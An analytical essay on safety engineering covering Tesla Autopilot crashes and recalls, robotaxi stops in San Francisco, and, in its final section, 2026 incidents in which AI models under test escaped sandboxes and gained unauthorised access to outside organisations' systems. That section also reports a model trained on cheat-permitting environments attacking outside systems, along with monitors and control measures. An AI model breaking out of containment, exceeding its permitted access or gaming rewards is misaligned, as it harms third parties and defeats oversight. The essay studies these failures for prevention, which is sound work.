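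These figures support better driver monitoring more directly than they support limits on where people can use Autopilot. NHTSA did not report how many of the 467 crashes happened on roads with crossing traffic. The slippery-road group includes driving outside Tesla's recommended conditions, but maps do not show whether a road is wet. The figures also do not show that Autopilot crashes more often than a human driver would, because they do not include the miles driven with it. In 2017, the NTSB had asked NHTSA to collect that information.

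On 12 December 2023, Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 cars that NHTSA had investigated. The company stated that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse", although Electrek (2024) reports that it disagreed with NHTSA's findings. The remedy was a software update with more prominent warnings. According to a description quoted by Teslarati, the update also includes additional checks when drivers use Autosteer outside controlled-access highways or approach traffic lights and stop signs. Drivers who repeatedly fail to pay attention eventually lose access to Autosteer. Drivers can still use Autopilot outside its operating domain, though these measures make doing so more demanding.

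NHTSA opened a follow-up query in April 2024 to examine whether the remedy worked. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) mentions at least 20 crashes of updated cars. It also describes a test in which NHTSA covered the driver-facing camera and found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. ABC 17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla’s recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot* explains that part of the remedy required the owner to opt in and that a driver could easily reverse it. In Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*, Phil Koopman, who co-wrote the study on safety arguments for road testing, accused Tesla of attempting the smallest remedy it could get away with.

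Twenty crashes among two million cars do not prove that the update had no effect, since some drivers will misuse any system. The camera test is more informative, because it suggests that a driver could defeat part of the improvement with a piece of tape. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) records that Tesla had updated 2,007,492 cars, almost 99 per cent of the total, by January 2026. That figure does not measure how drivers behave. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion to its query.

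### The Key Largo verdict

A jury has also divided responsibility between Tesla and a driver. On 25 April 2019, eight weeks after the Delray Beach crash, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. He bent down to pick up his phone, and the car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph. It hit a parked Chevrolet, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. A road with a stop sign is not a limited-access highway, so Autopilot was again operating outside the conditions in Tesla's manual.

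In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible for a passer-by's death. The jury awarded about 43 million dollars in compensation and 200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, according to 快科技's Chinese news report *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, or about 129 million. They argue that excessive damages discourage useful innovation.

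The appeal was still under way in November 2026. Tesla blames the driver's recklessness and denies that a defect caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The plaintiffs reply that the jury heard enough evidence that Autopilot was defective and that McGee had been misled about its safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). A manufacturers' association has backed Tesla, arguing that the verdict punishes carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*).

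The jury's percentages are a judgement about liability, not a measure of how much a restriction would have reduced the risk. They show that a court can hold a manufacturer partly responsible for a crash even when it holds the driver mainly responsible.

### Full Self-Driving and the limits of visibility

Tesla also sells a more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which can follow a route, turn and change lanes but still requires an attentive driver. It is meant for ordinary streets, so banning it from roads with crossing traffic would defeat its purpose. Two NHTSA investigations concern how well it performs.

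One investigation, opened in October 2025, covers 2.88 million cars and traffic violations such as running red lights. *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency 新华社, counts 58 complaints and other reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. These are alleged failures in situations the system is supposed to handle, so restricting it to its operating domain would not prevent them.

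The other investigation is closer to the Autopilot dispute. NHTSA opened it in October 2024 after crashes in sun glare, fog or dust. The software has a form of ODD monitoring that should alert the driver when the cameras can't see well enough. In the nine crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this function gave no alert or gave one only immediately before the crash, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. Tesla updated the function after that death, but the new version would have affected only three of the nine crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation, which covers about 3.2 million cars, to an engineering analysis, often the last step before a recall.

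*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes further deaths in crashes where Tesla's systems were reportedly in use. The federal records are redacted, and without knowing the type of road, the weather and the driver's behaviour, outsiders cannot tell whether a domain limit would have made a difference.

### Can a responsible driver cover the excluded conditions?

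The evidence supports the core of Tesla's position. In both truck crashes, an attentive driver could have avoided the collision, and the truck driver had broken the rules first. The Williston driver had eight speeding violations in about five years and needed repeated reminders to touch the wheel. Drivers also sometimes cause crashes by overriding the automation. *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, July 2026) describes one such case.

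The Delray Beach driver had a "Safe Driver" designation on his licence, drove the same road to work every day and was not on the phone. His wife, who had ridden with him while he used Autopilot, described him as vigilant. If drivers like him can miss a truck, a manufacturer cannot rely on warnings to careless drivers to prevent such crashes.

The 211 frontal crashes support the same conclusion. They show that lapses happen often enough for a manufacturer to expect them, as research on automation complacency had predicted before Tesla's first fatal crash. They don't show how often attentive drivers prevented a crash, which Tesla would need to know to show that supervision generally works. Tesla's argument also relies on the driver both to decide where Autopilot is suitable and to supervise it there. Someone who overestimates Autopilot is likely to do both badly, so supervision is a poor safeguard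 against mistakes about where to use it.

Christopher Hart, an NTSB board member, wrote in a statement attached to the NTSB's Williston report that few owners read the manual, and that even one who did could reasonably think US-27A was a highway. A driver can hardly take responsibility for staying within a boundary this unclear. Hart also thought the name "Autopilot" might lead people to believe they did not need to pay attention.

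### What a restriction could have prevented, and its price

The NTSB's position fits the two truck crashes, because a rule that allowed Autosteer only on limited-access roads would have made it unavailable on both highways. The Williston car already classified roads and used the result to set a speed limit, and the NTSB found that level 2 systems could determine whether a road was suitable. Tesla could therefore have written the rule in software and sent it to existing cars, as it did with later updates. Getting the car to detect crossing trucks would have been much harder, as the Mercedes in NHTSA's test could not do it either.

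Maps contain mistakes, however, and the car still needs a safe way to hand over control when it reaches the end of a permitted road. A map would also not prevent crashes on motorways. In October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two police officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on. Investigators had not confirmed this, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. If Full Self-Driving was on, a road-type restriction would have allowed it, because interstates are limited-access roads.

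For such cases, monitoring the driver is more useful. Tesla sensed force on the steering wheel, which was cheap but a poor indication of where the driver was looking. Better technology was already on sale. Cadillac's 2018 CT6 tracked the driver's head with an infrared camera, and Toyota had put eye tracking in its Lexus cars. A camera system might have warned the Delray Beach driver within a few seconds, although nobody knows where he was looking. Such a system doesn't depend on a map, but it needs suitable hardware, and drivers may try to cover the camera.

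The main drawback of a map-based limit is that drivers could have used Autopilot on fewer roads. Neither road on the Williston driver's trip was a limited-access road, so a strict limit would have prevented all 37 minutes of his Autopilot use. For an owner who mostly drives on roads like these, the system would have been nearly useless. Tesla could have reduced this loss by blocking only Autosteer, so that drivers had to steer but could still use cruise control. It could also have extended the 45 mph cap to every road with junctions. At 45 mph instead of 74, a driver has about 64 per cent more time over the same distance, but a car that slow is itself a hazard on a 65 mph highway.

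Restricting Autopilot would also reduce safety if it prevented more crashes on these roads than it caused. Checking this would require mileage and crash figures broken down by type of road. Until Tesla can show such a benefit, a restriction would mean some lost convenience for its customers, while other road users would no longer depend on a stranger paying attention to Autopilot where its own manual advises against using it.

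## Robotaxis, blocked streets and losses other than injury

Tesla could tell its customers to take over, but a robotaxi has nobody at the wheel, so it usually stops when its software cannot handle a situation. A stopped car seldom injures anyone, but it can delay buses, other drivers and ambulances. San Francisco's emergency services have complained about these delays since at least 2023, so the city is a good test of the objection that an analysis based on injury sets aside other losses.

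### Why a stop counts as safe

A minimal risk condition is meant to make a crash less likely. A car at 30 mph covers more than 13 metres a second, so if its software has misread a junction, it could hit someone before anyone can help. A stationary car can't run anyone over, though other vehicles can still run into it. Stopping also gives remote staff time to advise the software. Alphabet's robotaxi company, Waymo, also calls the minimal risk condition a "fallback" in its safety report (Waymo, 2020).

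To reach a minimal risk condition, a car can pull over or stop in its lane, though *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) mentions stopping in the lane only for favourable conditions. Pulling over takes longer and requires driving through surroundings that the car's software may have just failed to interpret. Stopping in the lane is quicker but blocks traffic. In both cases, "minimal" refers mainly to the risk of a crash, so a car can be in a minimal risk condition while blocking a fire engine.

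### How ISO 26262 treats a blocked street

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazardous event on the severity of the possible harm, the exposure to the situation in which it could happen, and how well the driver or others could control the event (Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2024, *Risk Management Core*). The ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level, which sets the safety measures engineers must apply.

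The standard counts only injury to people as harm, so engineers have no harm to rate when a stopped car makes 40 bus passengers late, however often it happens.

A blocked street can also be excluded from the analysis before anyone rates it. In ISO 26262, a hazard comes from malfunctioning behaviour, which means a failure or behaviour the designers did not intend. A car that stops because its designers programmed it to stop in uncertain situations is working as intended. ISO 21448 does cover shortcomings in the intended behaviour, but it uses the same definition of risk. The definition of loss in UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, extends to property, the environment and animals but does not mention blocked roads.

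A delayed ambulance is different, because the patient may suffer physical harm. An engineer who traces the stop that far can give it a high severity, but may then give it a very low exposure. Suppose that an ambulance on an urgent call uses a given street once every 500 hours. A robotaxi that blocks the street for ten minutes has this chance of being in the way:

(1/6 hour) / (500 hours) = 1/3,000

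That looks negligible for one stop. A fleet that blocks streets 50 times a day, however, would obstruct an ambulance about every 60 days. The figures get much worse in a disaster. If 100 cars each block a street for two hours while urgent calls triple, the expected number of obstructed ambulances is

100 × 2 × 3/500 = 1.2

These invented numbers illustrate why an estimate for one car on an ordinary day can be misleading. An earthquake could cause both the stops and the emergencies, much as one software flaw could blank both of a helicopter's displays. According to Koopman and Widen, ISO 26262 does not explicitly require engineers to examine how unrelated hazards interact or to add up the risk of the whole system.

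### The complaints of 2023

By early August 2023, San Francisco's emergency responders had reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work. By the end of the month, the fire department had counted 74. Eleven of these were in the area around the Tenderloin, a small, poor district with one of the country's highest levels of emergency activity.

Koopman and Widen write that none of the incidents had definitively harmed anyone. They still consider the incidents safety problems, because the robotaxis delayed responders and diverted attention from emergencies. The number of incidents cannot show that robotaxis were worse than human drivers, because there is no matching figure for how often human drivers got in the way. Koopman and Widen acknowledge that people make the same kinds of mistakes.

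That August, a long line of robotaxis also came to a standstill in the city. One explanation was that a concert had overloaded the mobile phone network, although the concert was not on the street where the cars stopped. In 2024, Koopman and Widen asked what would happen if an earthquake cut communications or the power to traffic signals. Events in San Francisco partly answered that question in 2025.

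### The power cut of December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut left nearly 130,000 people in San Francisco without electricity and put out traffic signals across about a third of the city. Waymo's cars stopped where they were or pulled over with their hazard lights on, and some blocked intersections, according to Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025). Waymo suspended its service until Sunday evening.

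Waymo had prepared for dark signals. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) explains that the company's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes requests confirmation from a person that it is making the safest choice. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but they sent so many requests that a backlog built up, and some cars waited in already congested streets.

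Such a backlog can form quickly. Suppose that 30 remote assistants each need two minutes per request. They can easily handle 30 requests spread over an hour. If 300 cars ask at the same moment, the assistants need ten rounds, and the last car gets its answer after 20 minutes. The waiting cars together block the city's streets, even though each one is following a cautious rule.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment. They worked in smaller power cuts, according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, but Waymo decided after the December failure to adapt them to its current scale. The company's explanation is evidence of a design decision that implied accepting the risk, but not that anyone at Waymo had written down a city-wide surge of requests and judged it acceptable. The episode still resembles a scenario that was accepted during a trial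 and not reviewed when the fleet grew.

Waymo also could not easily have called the scenario not applicable. Its operational design domain covers all types of road open to ride-hailing, including city streets, and Waymo (2026) says the domain had not changed since the state approved it in March 2025. The rule for dark signals also shows that the company expected its cars to encounter them.

During the power cut, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park so that it could return them to their depots in waves, as Smart Cities Dive (2025) reports. Within days it announced a software update to help the cars recognise a power cut and cross dark intersections more decisively, so it could probably have made such a change beforehand. However, the checks existed to prevent crashes, and a car that asks for fewer of them has to judge more dark intersections correctly by itself.

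Faster answers alone might not have cleared the streets. Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law and policy, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others. The assistants may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

### The fireworks of July 2026

More than 100,000 people came to San Francisco's waterfront for the fireworks on 4 July 2026. Dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic. More than 30 were stranded in the show's only parking area, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026), and shuttle buses could not get through.

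Many people in the area lost mobile phone service. In ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026), Koopman explains that a robotaxi without communications cannot get help, and that a few dozen remote assistants cannot free 100 cars at once. Some cars ran out of power, and tow trucks could not reach them. CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations* reports that some removals took three to four hours.

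The organisers had set up a geofence in advance, a virtual boundary for managing traffic, but the robotaxis still formed queues. At Lake and Arguello streets, a disabled Waymo stopped and other robotaxis waited behind it instead of driving around it, according to SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026). Human drivers behind them slowly realised that the line was not moving and overtook it car by car.

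This is the best evidence in the San Francisco record that a known and fairly simple safeguard was missing. Two years earlier, Koopman and Widen suggested that robotaxis should avoid a road where another robotaxi has got stuck. The rule is harder to implement than it sounds, because Waymo would have to make it work without a phone connection, perhaps by having each car recognise a stationary Waymo ahead.

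Waymo blamed "extreme traffic congestion" for the disruption. This is partly fair, because the closure of the Golden Gate Bridge had added to the traffic and there would have been long queues even without robotaxis. Nobody has published an estimate of how much of the delay the robotaxis caused. Waymo also points out that it had successfully served other major events, including World Cup matches.

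### When a delay becomes an injury

A blocked street can injure someone by delaying an ambulance, as in the invented case of the shuttle outside the ambulance bay. In San Francisco, this remains a serious risk, but no injury has been proven. Koopman and Widen cite an August 2023 press report of a death possibly connected to a robotaxi, but conclude that nobody had definitively shown harm. After the fireworks, the city's mayor, Daniel Lurie, warned that the same stalled cars could have blocked responders in a major emergency.

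NHTSA (2026) took a stronger position in a letter to developers on 8 July. It had documented several cases of driverless cars entering emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, or failing to respond to signs such as flares and smoke. The agency called this a "functional insufficiency", the term ISO 21448 uses for shortcomings in a system's specification or performance. It also rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". The letter includes no example of a patient harmed by a delay.

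Such proof is hard to obtain even if the harm is real. Suppose a ten-minute delay raises the risk of death for some patients from 20 to 30 per cent. Of 100 such patients who are delayed, 30 die, but 20 would have died anyway. No doctor can tell which ten deaths the delay caused, so an investigation of any single case would probably be inconclusive. A log with no proven injuries is therefore weak evidence that the stops are harmless. The lack of proof still matters, because nobody knows how many urgent patients the robotaxis delayed, or for how long.

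Officials also seem to take a stop more seriously when it blocks first responders. According to Autonomy Global's *Driving Autonomy, Defending Stability*, Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, has classed long stops in traffic lanes as odd but annoying behaviour rather than something more serious. In his letter, he calls a car that cannot safely interact with first responders a danger to the public. But the car may behave identically in both cases, and its software cannot predict whether an ambulance will need the street five minutes later.

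California introduced rules for such emergencies on 1 July, three days before the fireworks. Companies must answer a dedicated hotline within 30 seconds, provide two-way communication in each car and support emergency geofencing, according to GrowSF's *Kevin Mullin Proposes Federal Robotaxi Rules* (2026). Mullin, a member of Congress, wants similar nationwide rules that would give companies two minutes to comply with a responder's geofence request. Pho (2026) writes in *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* that these standards would "on paper" keep robotaxis out of responders' way. A geofence can stop more cars from entering, but it does not free those already stuck inside. Lurie went further, asking the state to require companies to keep disabled cars from blocking lanes.

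### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

A car that always clears the lane can do more harm than one that stays where it stopped. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but also hit the pedestrian, then stopped. Its software then lost track of the pedestrian and moved the car towards the side of the road. The car dragged the pedestrian, who ended up pinned almost entirely under its rear.

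If the car had stayed in the lane, it would have blocked the street but not dragged the pedestrian. The crash is a strong argument against any rule that requires a car to clear the lane without checking what is around and underneath it.

The case is much weaker evidence that concern for traffic caused the injury. An analyst who considered only injury could also have chosen to have the car pull over, so that other vehicles wouldn't run into it. Designers may also want to keep traffic moving or make room for an ambulance. Koopman and Widen describe what the car did, but not which of these aims lay behind it.

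Cruise tried to present the crash as unforeseeable. The first collision was unusual, but Koopman and Widen object to what came after it. A car that has just hit a person should not move until someone or some sensor has located that person. Engineers can foresee the need for this rule without foreseeing how the person came to be in front of the car. If Cruise's claim is true, its designers overlooked the scenario rather than considering it and setting it aside.

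The rule would also keep the lane blocked when an ambulance needs to reach the victim. That is the right choice here, because moving the car would certainly endanger the person underneath it, while the ambulance crew can usually stop nearby and walk.

### Safety as a set of constraints

If injury is too narrow a measure, engineers need another way to decide what counts. Koopman and Widen propose defining acceptable safety as meeting every safety constraint, and requiring a safety case to show that the system does. A safety constraint is a limit that stakeholders impose on risk or on another aspect of the system. With the sign ∧ for "and", as in the definition of the shuttle's operating domain, the condition looks like this:

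Acceptable = C₁ ∧ C₂ ∧ … ∧ Cₙ

C₁ might be a limit on the total risk of injury. C₂ might require the car to leave the travel lanes when a fire engine is nearby with its lights and siren on, even if the software sees no risk of a collision. A car that breaks C₂ is not acceptable, however well it does on C₁. Under the more usual approach, a developer could point to a low overall crash rate and treat the failure to make way for the fire engine as a minor exception.

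Koopman and Widen give a more extreme example, in which automated cars halve total road deaths but double pedestrian deaths. Many people would reject that trade. Koopman and Widen also have a practical reason for using constraints, since a developer can follow a rule about fire engines but cannot analyse every way its cars might affect a city.

Their definition of loss includes "negative societal externalities", meaning bad effects on other people, such as delays for drivers stuck behind a stopped robotaxi. A loss counts no matter who is to blame, so Waymo could not take the July congestion off its list by showing that the crowds had caused most of it.

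Constraints can conflict, however. After the Cruise crash, a rule to make way for a fire engine would have required the car to move, while a rule about the pedestrian would have required it to stay. If both rules are absolute, the car has no permitted action, so the developer has to decide in advance which one takes priority.

In *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk*, Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) address losses other than injury with an order of priority. They define harm as the violation of something stakeholders value, and people can rank their values. Developers have to balance physical wellbeing and mobility, for example, because a car that stops whenever it is uncertain is of little use as transport. Nolte and colleagues also criticise Koopman and Widen for adding the term "loss", since existing definitions of risk already allow for wider kinds of harm. The disagreement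 makes little practical difference for a blocked street, because both approaches include it among the harms to be analysed.

The laws that Nolte and colleagues reviewed differ in how they treat losses other than injury. The European Union's rules for automated vehicles mostly treat safety as protecting life and limb, though they also require cars to adapt to the flow of traffic. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 mentions inconvenience to the public. A German regulation names traffic flow alongside life and limb, and requires that a vehicle be removed immediately if its minimal risk condition endangers road safety or traffic flow.

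The German rule covers the kind of stop that blocked streets in San Francisco, but Nolte and colleagues consider it contradictory if read literally, because every such stop leaves some risk. The rule would also have been impossible to obey on 4 July, when tow trucks needed hours to get through. Nolte and colleagues recommend that lawmakers name the different kinds of harm and encourage developers to record why they traded one against another. Such a record would at least show outsiders that the developer had considered a blocked street.

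### Does a longer list draw attention away from injury?

A team that analyzes traffic delays, lost customers and bad publicity along with deaths has less time for the scenarios that could kill someone. It may also rank another kind of loss above a possible death, as the electric aircraft project did when it scored a late certificate above a potentially fatal landing request. The project could not have made that mistake if it had limited its analysis to injury, because it would not have scored the late certificate.

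The problem there was how the project combined the losses, not that it had listed them. An invented comparison of three robotaxi designs, with figures per million miles, shows the difference.

| Design | Injuries | Minutes of blocked lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once and stay | 2.0 | 600 |
| Always pull over | 2.6 | 100 |
| Pull over only after locating everyone nearby | 2.0 | 180 |

A longer list of losses can lead a team to choose a design that injures more people. Suppose the team adds the two losses together and treats 500 blocked minutes as equal to one injury. Stopping at once scores 2.0 + 600/500 = 3.2, and always pulling over scores 2.6 + 100/500 = 2.8. If these are the only designs, the team picks always pulling over because its total is lower, despite the additional injuries.

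If the team counts only injuries, it picks the design that stops at once and has no reason to develop the third. If it ranks injuries first and uses blocked minutes to break ties, it picks the third design, which injures no more people and blocks the lane for less than a third as long. The team makes the same choice if it sets limits of 2.0 injuries and 200 blocked minutes. Those limits also rule out both of the simpler designs, so a team that has only those two must look for another.

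The process Salem and colleagues describe allows such a ranking. Weighing different kinds of risk is a separate step, and an engineer may have to judge the same risk against several criteria. A blocked street could then count both as lost mobility and as a possible injury to a patient. This takes extra work, but the team can do the injury assessment first.

Regulators, at least, have continued to pay attention to crashes while dealing with blocked streets. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo off the state's freeways because of an "imminent hazard". KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that Waymo linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. This is only modest reassurance about engineering teams, since a state agency does not face the same deadlines.

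A strict ranking can also give too much weight to a small difference in injuries. If the third design caused 2.01 injuries per million miles instead of 2.0, the team would have to reject it and accept 420 more blocked minutes over the same distance. Over 100 million miles, that is 700 hours of blocked lanes to prevent one injury. At the earlier invented rate of one urgent ambulance per street every 500 hours, those 700 hours would obstruct one or two ambulances. Any harm to their patients would also count as injury, so the team would have to estimate it before it could say which design injures fewer people.

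## AI model tests assumed to be isolated from real systems

In 2026, several developers discovered that their AI models had got out of the sandboxes used to test them. A sandbox is a closed computing environment that keeps a model's actions away from real systems. Developers can usually run their tests in one, whereas a car tested on a public street can hit a stranger, as Uber's did. As long as the sandbox is closed, harm to outsiders seems not applicable, whatever the model does inside.

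On 30 July, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, disclosed that models under test had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations. Nine days earlier, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Meta and Google have disclosed similar incidents.

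### What the testers believed

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests of hacking skill in which a model searches a made-up computer network for a hidden piece of information. An outside company, Irregular, provided the environments. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. The models did have access, because the two companies had misunderstood each other and the environment was misconfigured, but neither company knew this.

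Anthropic ran these tests without the safeguards of its released products because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. After its assumption that the tests were isolated from real systems had proved false, the company wrote that omitting the safeguards is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

The instructions also led the models into the same error, and they mostly mistook the real systems they found for part of the exercise. In STPA terms, the engineers and the models shared a faulty process model. In the most serious incident, a model obtained credentials and several hundred rows of an organisation's data. An analysis limited to injury would have left out this loss.

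Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found unauthorised access in six, four of them involving the same organisation. That is about one run in 23,500, which is enough to matter when a developer runs hundreds of thousands of tests. The first two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed anything, so a lack of complaints would have been poor evidence that the sandbox was isolated.

The review covered only the runs in which Anthropic believed a model could have reached the internet, and the automated search for such runs missed some. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the company found in August among the missed runs. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. All four incidents happened in environments from the same partner. By contrast, METR (2026),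 a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found no evidence in an initial scan that models had hacked outsiders during its tests.

Other incidents involved different assumptions. OpenAI's environment was isolated, but not well enough to contain the models. The UK government's AI Security Institute had deliberately given a Claude model internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online. Checking whether the environment was connected to the internet would have exposed Anthropic's mistake, but it would not have helped OpenAI or the Institute, which already knew its model had access.

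### What Anthropic paused and added

A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledged that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, how the environment was configured. The company had paused three kinds of work, including reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks.

| Work | Pause | Position on 31 August |
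|---|---|---|
| Outside partners' hacking tests of unreleased models | After the incidents | Running again under new rules |
| Anthropic's own hacking tests | Brief | Running again with new checks |
| Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks | Most training running again; some environments still closed |

Anthropic added a monitor that watches for attempts to leave a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also moved its riskier hacking tests into stronger sandboxes. Partners who test unreleased models with reduced safeguards now have to verify the isolation before every evaluation, monitor the runs as they happen and tell the model which systems it may access. They have to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment,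 because an instruction still applies if the engineers are wrong about whether the environment is connected.

Several of these measures took little effort. Anthropic wrote that some solutions might be simple, and that clearer instructions would probably have kept the models off the internet. It had most of the measures running within about five weeks. This supports the objection that once someone sets a scenario aside, it gets no design work, even when a remedy is readily available, though Anthropic is judging its own measures with hindsight.

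More isolation would also make some tests less realistic, because they need internet access. Developers run tests like these to find out which safeguards a model needs before release, so a long pause in this testing would leave them knowing less about their newest models.

### A disposition that nobody wrote down

No published hazard analysis appears to have recorded the assumption that isolation made the scenario of harm to outsiders not applicable. Anthropic and its partner instead set that scenario aside implicitly, by deciding to run models without the usual safeguards in an environment they believed to be closed.

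Someone had probably thought of the danger. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, published in June 2026, includes a description of a typical AI developer, compiled mainly from companies' own documents and from legislation. The description already mentions misconfigured sandboxes as a recognised condition in which a model could escape. However, there is no public sign that anyone had applied this general knowledge to these particular tests.

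A written entry like those in the shuttle record would have needed evidence and an owner, so someone would have had to check the connection, and the two companies would have had to agree on who. This might have been enough, since the fault was an open connection that neither company knew about. But Boeing wrote down its assumption about pilots and never tested it with the alarms that a faulty sensor would set off.

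Anthropic's account of its training includes decisions closer to recorded dispositions. Automated monitors flagged training environments in which a model could earn rewards by cheating. Human reviewers dismissed some of these warnings as false positives, and the flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic suspects that gaps in this quality control contributed to the incidents, and it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

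To test the idea, the company trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model would attack outside systems to complete its task, and none of the company's public models behaved as badly. The experiment shows that such training can produce this behaviour, but not that the dismissed warnings caused the real incidents.

### What hazard analyses of AI systems include

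*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts STPA to AI in a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). The guideline is based on three case studies: a statistical model that warns doctors of blood poisoning in premature babies, a learning system that sets insulin doses for people with diabetes, and image generators that artists use for storyboards.

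The analysis divides the losses into three categories. Safety-critical losses include death and injury. Performance-related losses include wasted time, money and reputation. Sociotechnical losses cover other harms to people and groups, such as a patient's loss of privacy or an artist's loss of creativity. The storyboard case has no safety-critical losses.

One common cause in the case studies was missing feedback between teams responsible for different parts of a system. For example, developers often train a model on data that another group collected for its own purposes, and the two groups never discuss the data. The misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner was a similar failure, although it concerned a test environment rather than a dataset.

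Rismani and colleagues also found a recurring scenario that they consider specific to AI. A developer retrains or updates a model, or people start using it for more things, and its abilities outgrow the assumptions and safeguards around it, even though nothing has broken. They argue that STPA does not typically consider such scenarios because engineers have traditionally applied it to systems with fixed capabilities. Their evidence is limited to three cases, none of which involved an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself. But the scenario seems more likely with agents, because a new ability lets an agent do things nobody planned for.

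The June 2026 paper applies STPA to a setting closer to the incidents, a generic developer whose staff use an AI agent to write code. It lists six losses: intellectual property, ethical or safety standards, reputation, revenue, legal compliance, and human control over the company's own infrastructure or code. It focuses on intellectual property and human control.

All six are losses to the developer. The paper leaves harm to society to a higher-level analysis, because combining the two would make the system's boundary unclear and the results too diffuse to act on. That choice is reasonable for a study of internal use. But a break-in at an outside organisation would count only through its effects on the developer, such as reputational damage or legal trouble. A developer that used this list for its tests could rank the scenario low if it expected little publicity.

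The analysis produced about 250 loss scenarios, which a language model grouped into 35 general types. One of these, "scope misinterpretation", describes a controller that understands its task more broadly or narrowly than intended. This type includes a model mistaking a real company for part of an exercise, so STPA can clearly produce the relevant scenario. The paper came too late to prevent the incidents, which began in January.

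The paper does not rank its findings, because outsiders lack the data to estimate severity and likelihood. It does discard one scenario, in which information leaks through side effects of the agent's work, as unrealistic under the controls it assumes. The scenario came from a companion method that examines how ordinary variations in daily work can combine to cause harm. That method starts by assuming that controls work, so the decision is defensible, and readers can see the reason and dispute it. A developer that copied the decision without checking its own controls would make the same mistake as the testers.

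### Why acceptance may not carry over to the next model

A false belief about isolation can go unnoticed for as long as the models are too weak to do any damage. The expected number of incidents is

runs × P(environment open) × P(model acts outside) × P(model succeeds)

The figures in this table are invented.

| Model | Runs | Environment open | Model acts outside | Model succeeds | Expected incidents |
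|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 |
| Later | 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 |
| Later and better behaved | 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 0.1 |

With the earlier model, 100 runs happen in an open environment, but the team will almost certainly see no incident. It might conclude that the isolation works, when the model is just not very capable. If the team keeps the same environment for the later model, the expected number of incidents rises a hundredfold. Uber's reliance on its operator was similarly tied to a stage of development, although an operator's attention can decline gradually, while a team can switch to a new model overnight.

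The June 2026 paper calls this a "model swap discontinuity", in which the model changes at once but the monitoring is still set for the old one. The paper's safety constraints require safeguards to match the model's actual capabilities at all times. If the capabilities exceed the safeguards, the developer has to detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict what the model may do.

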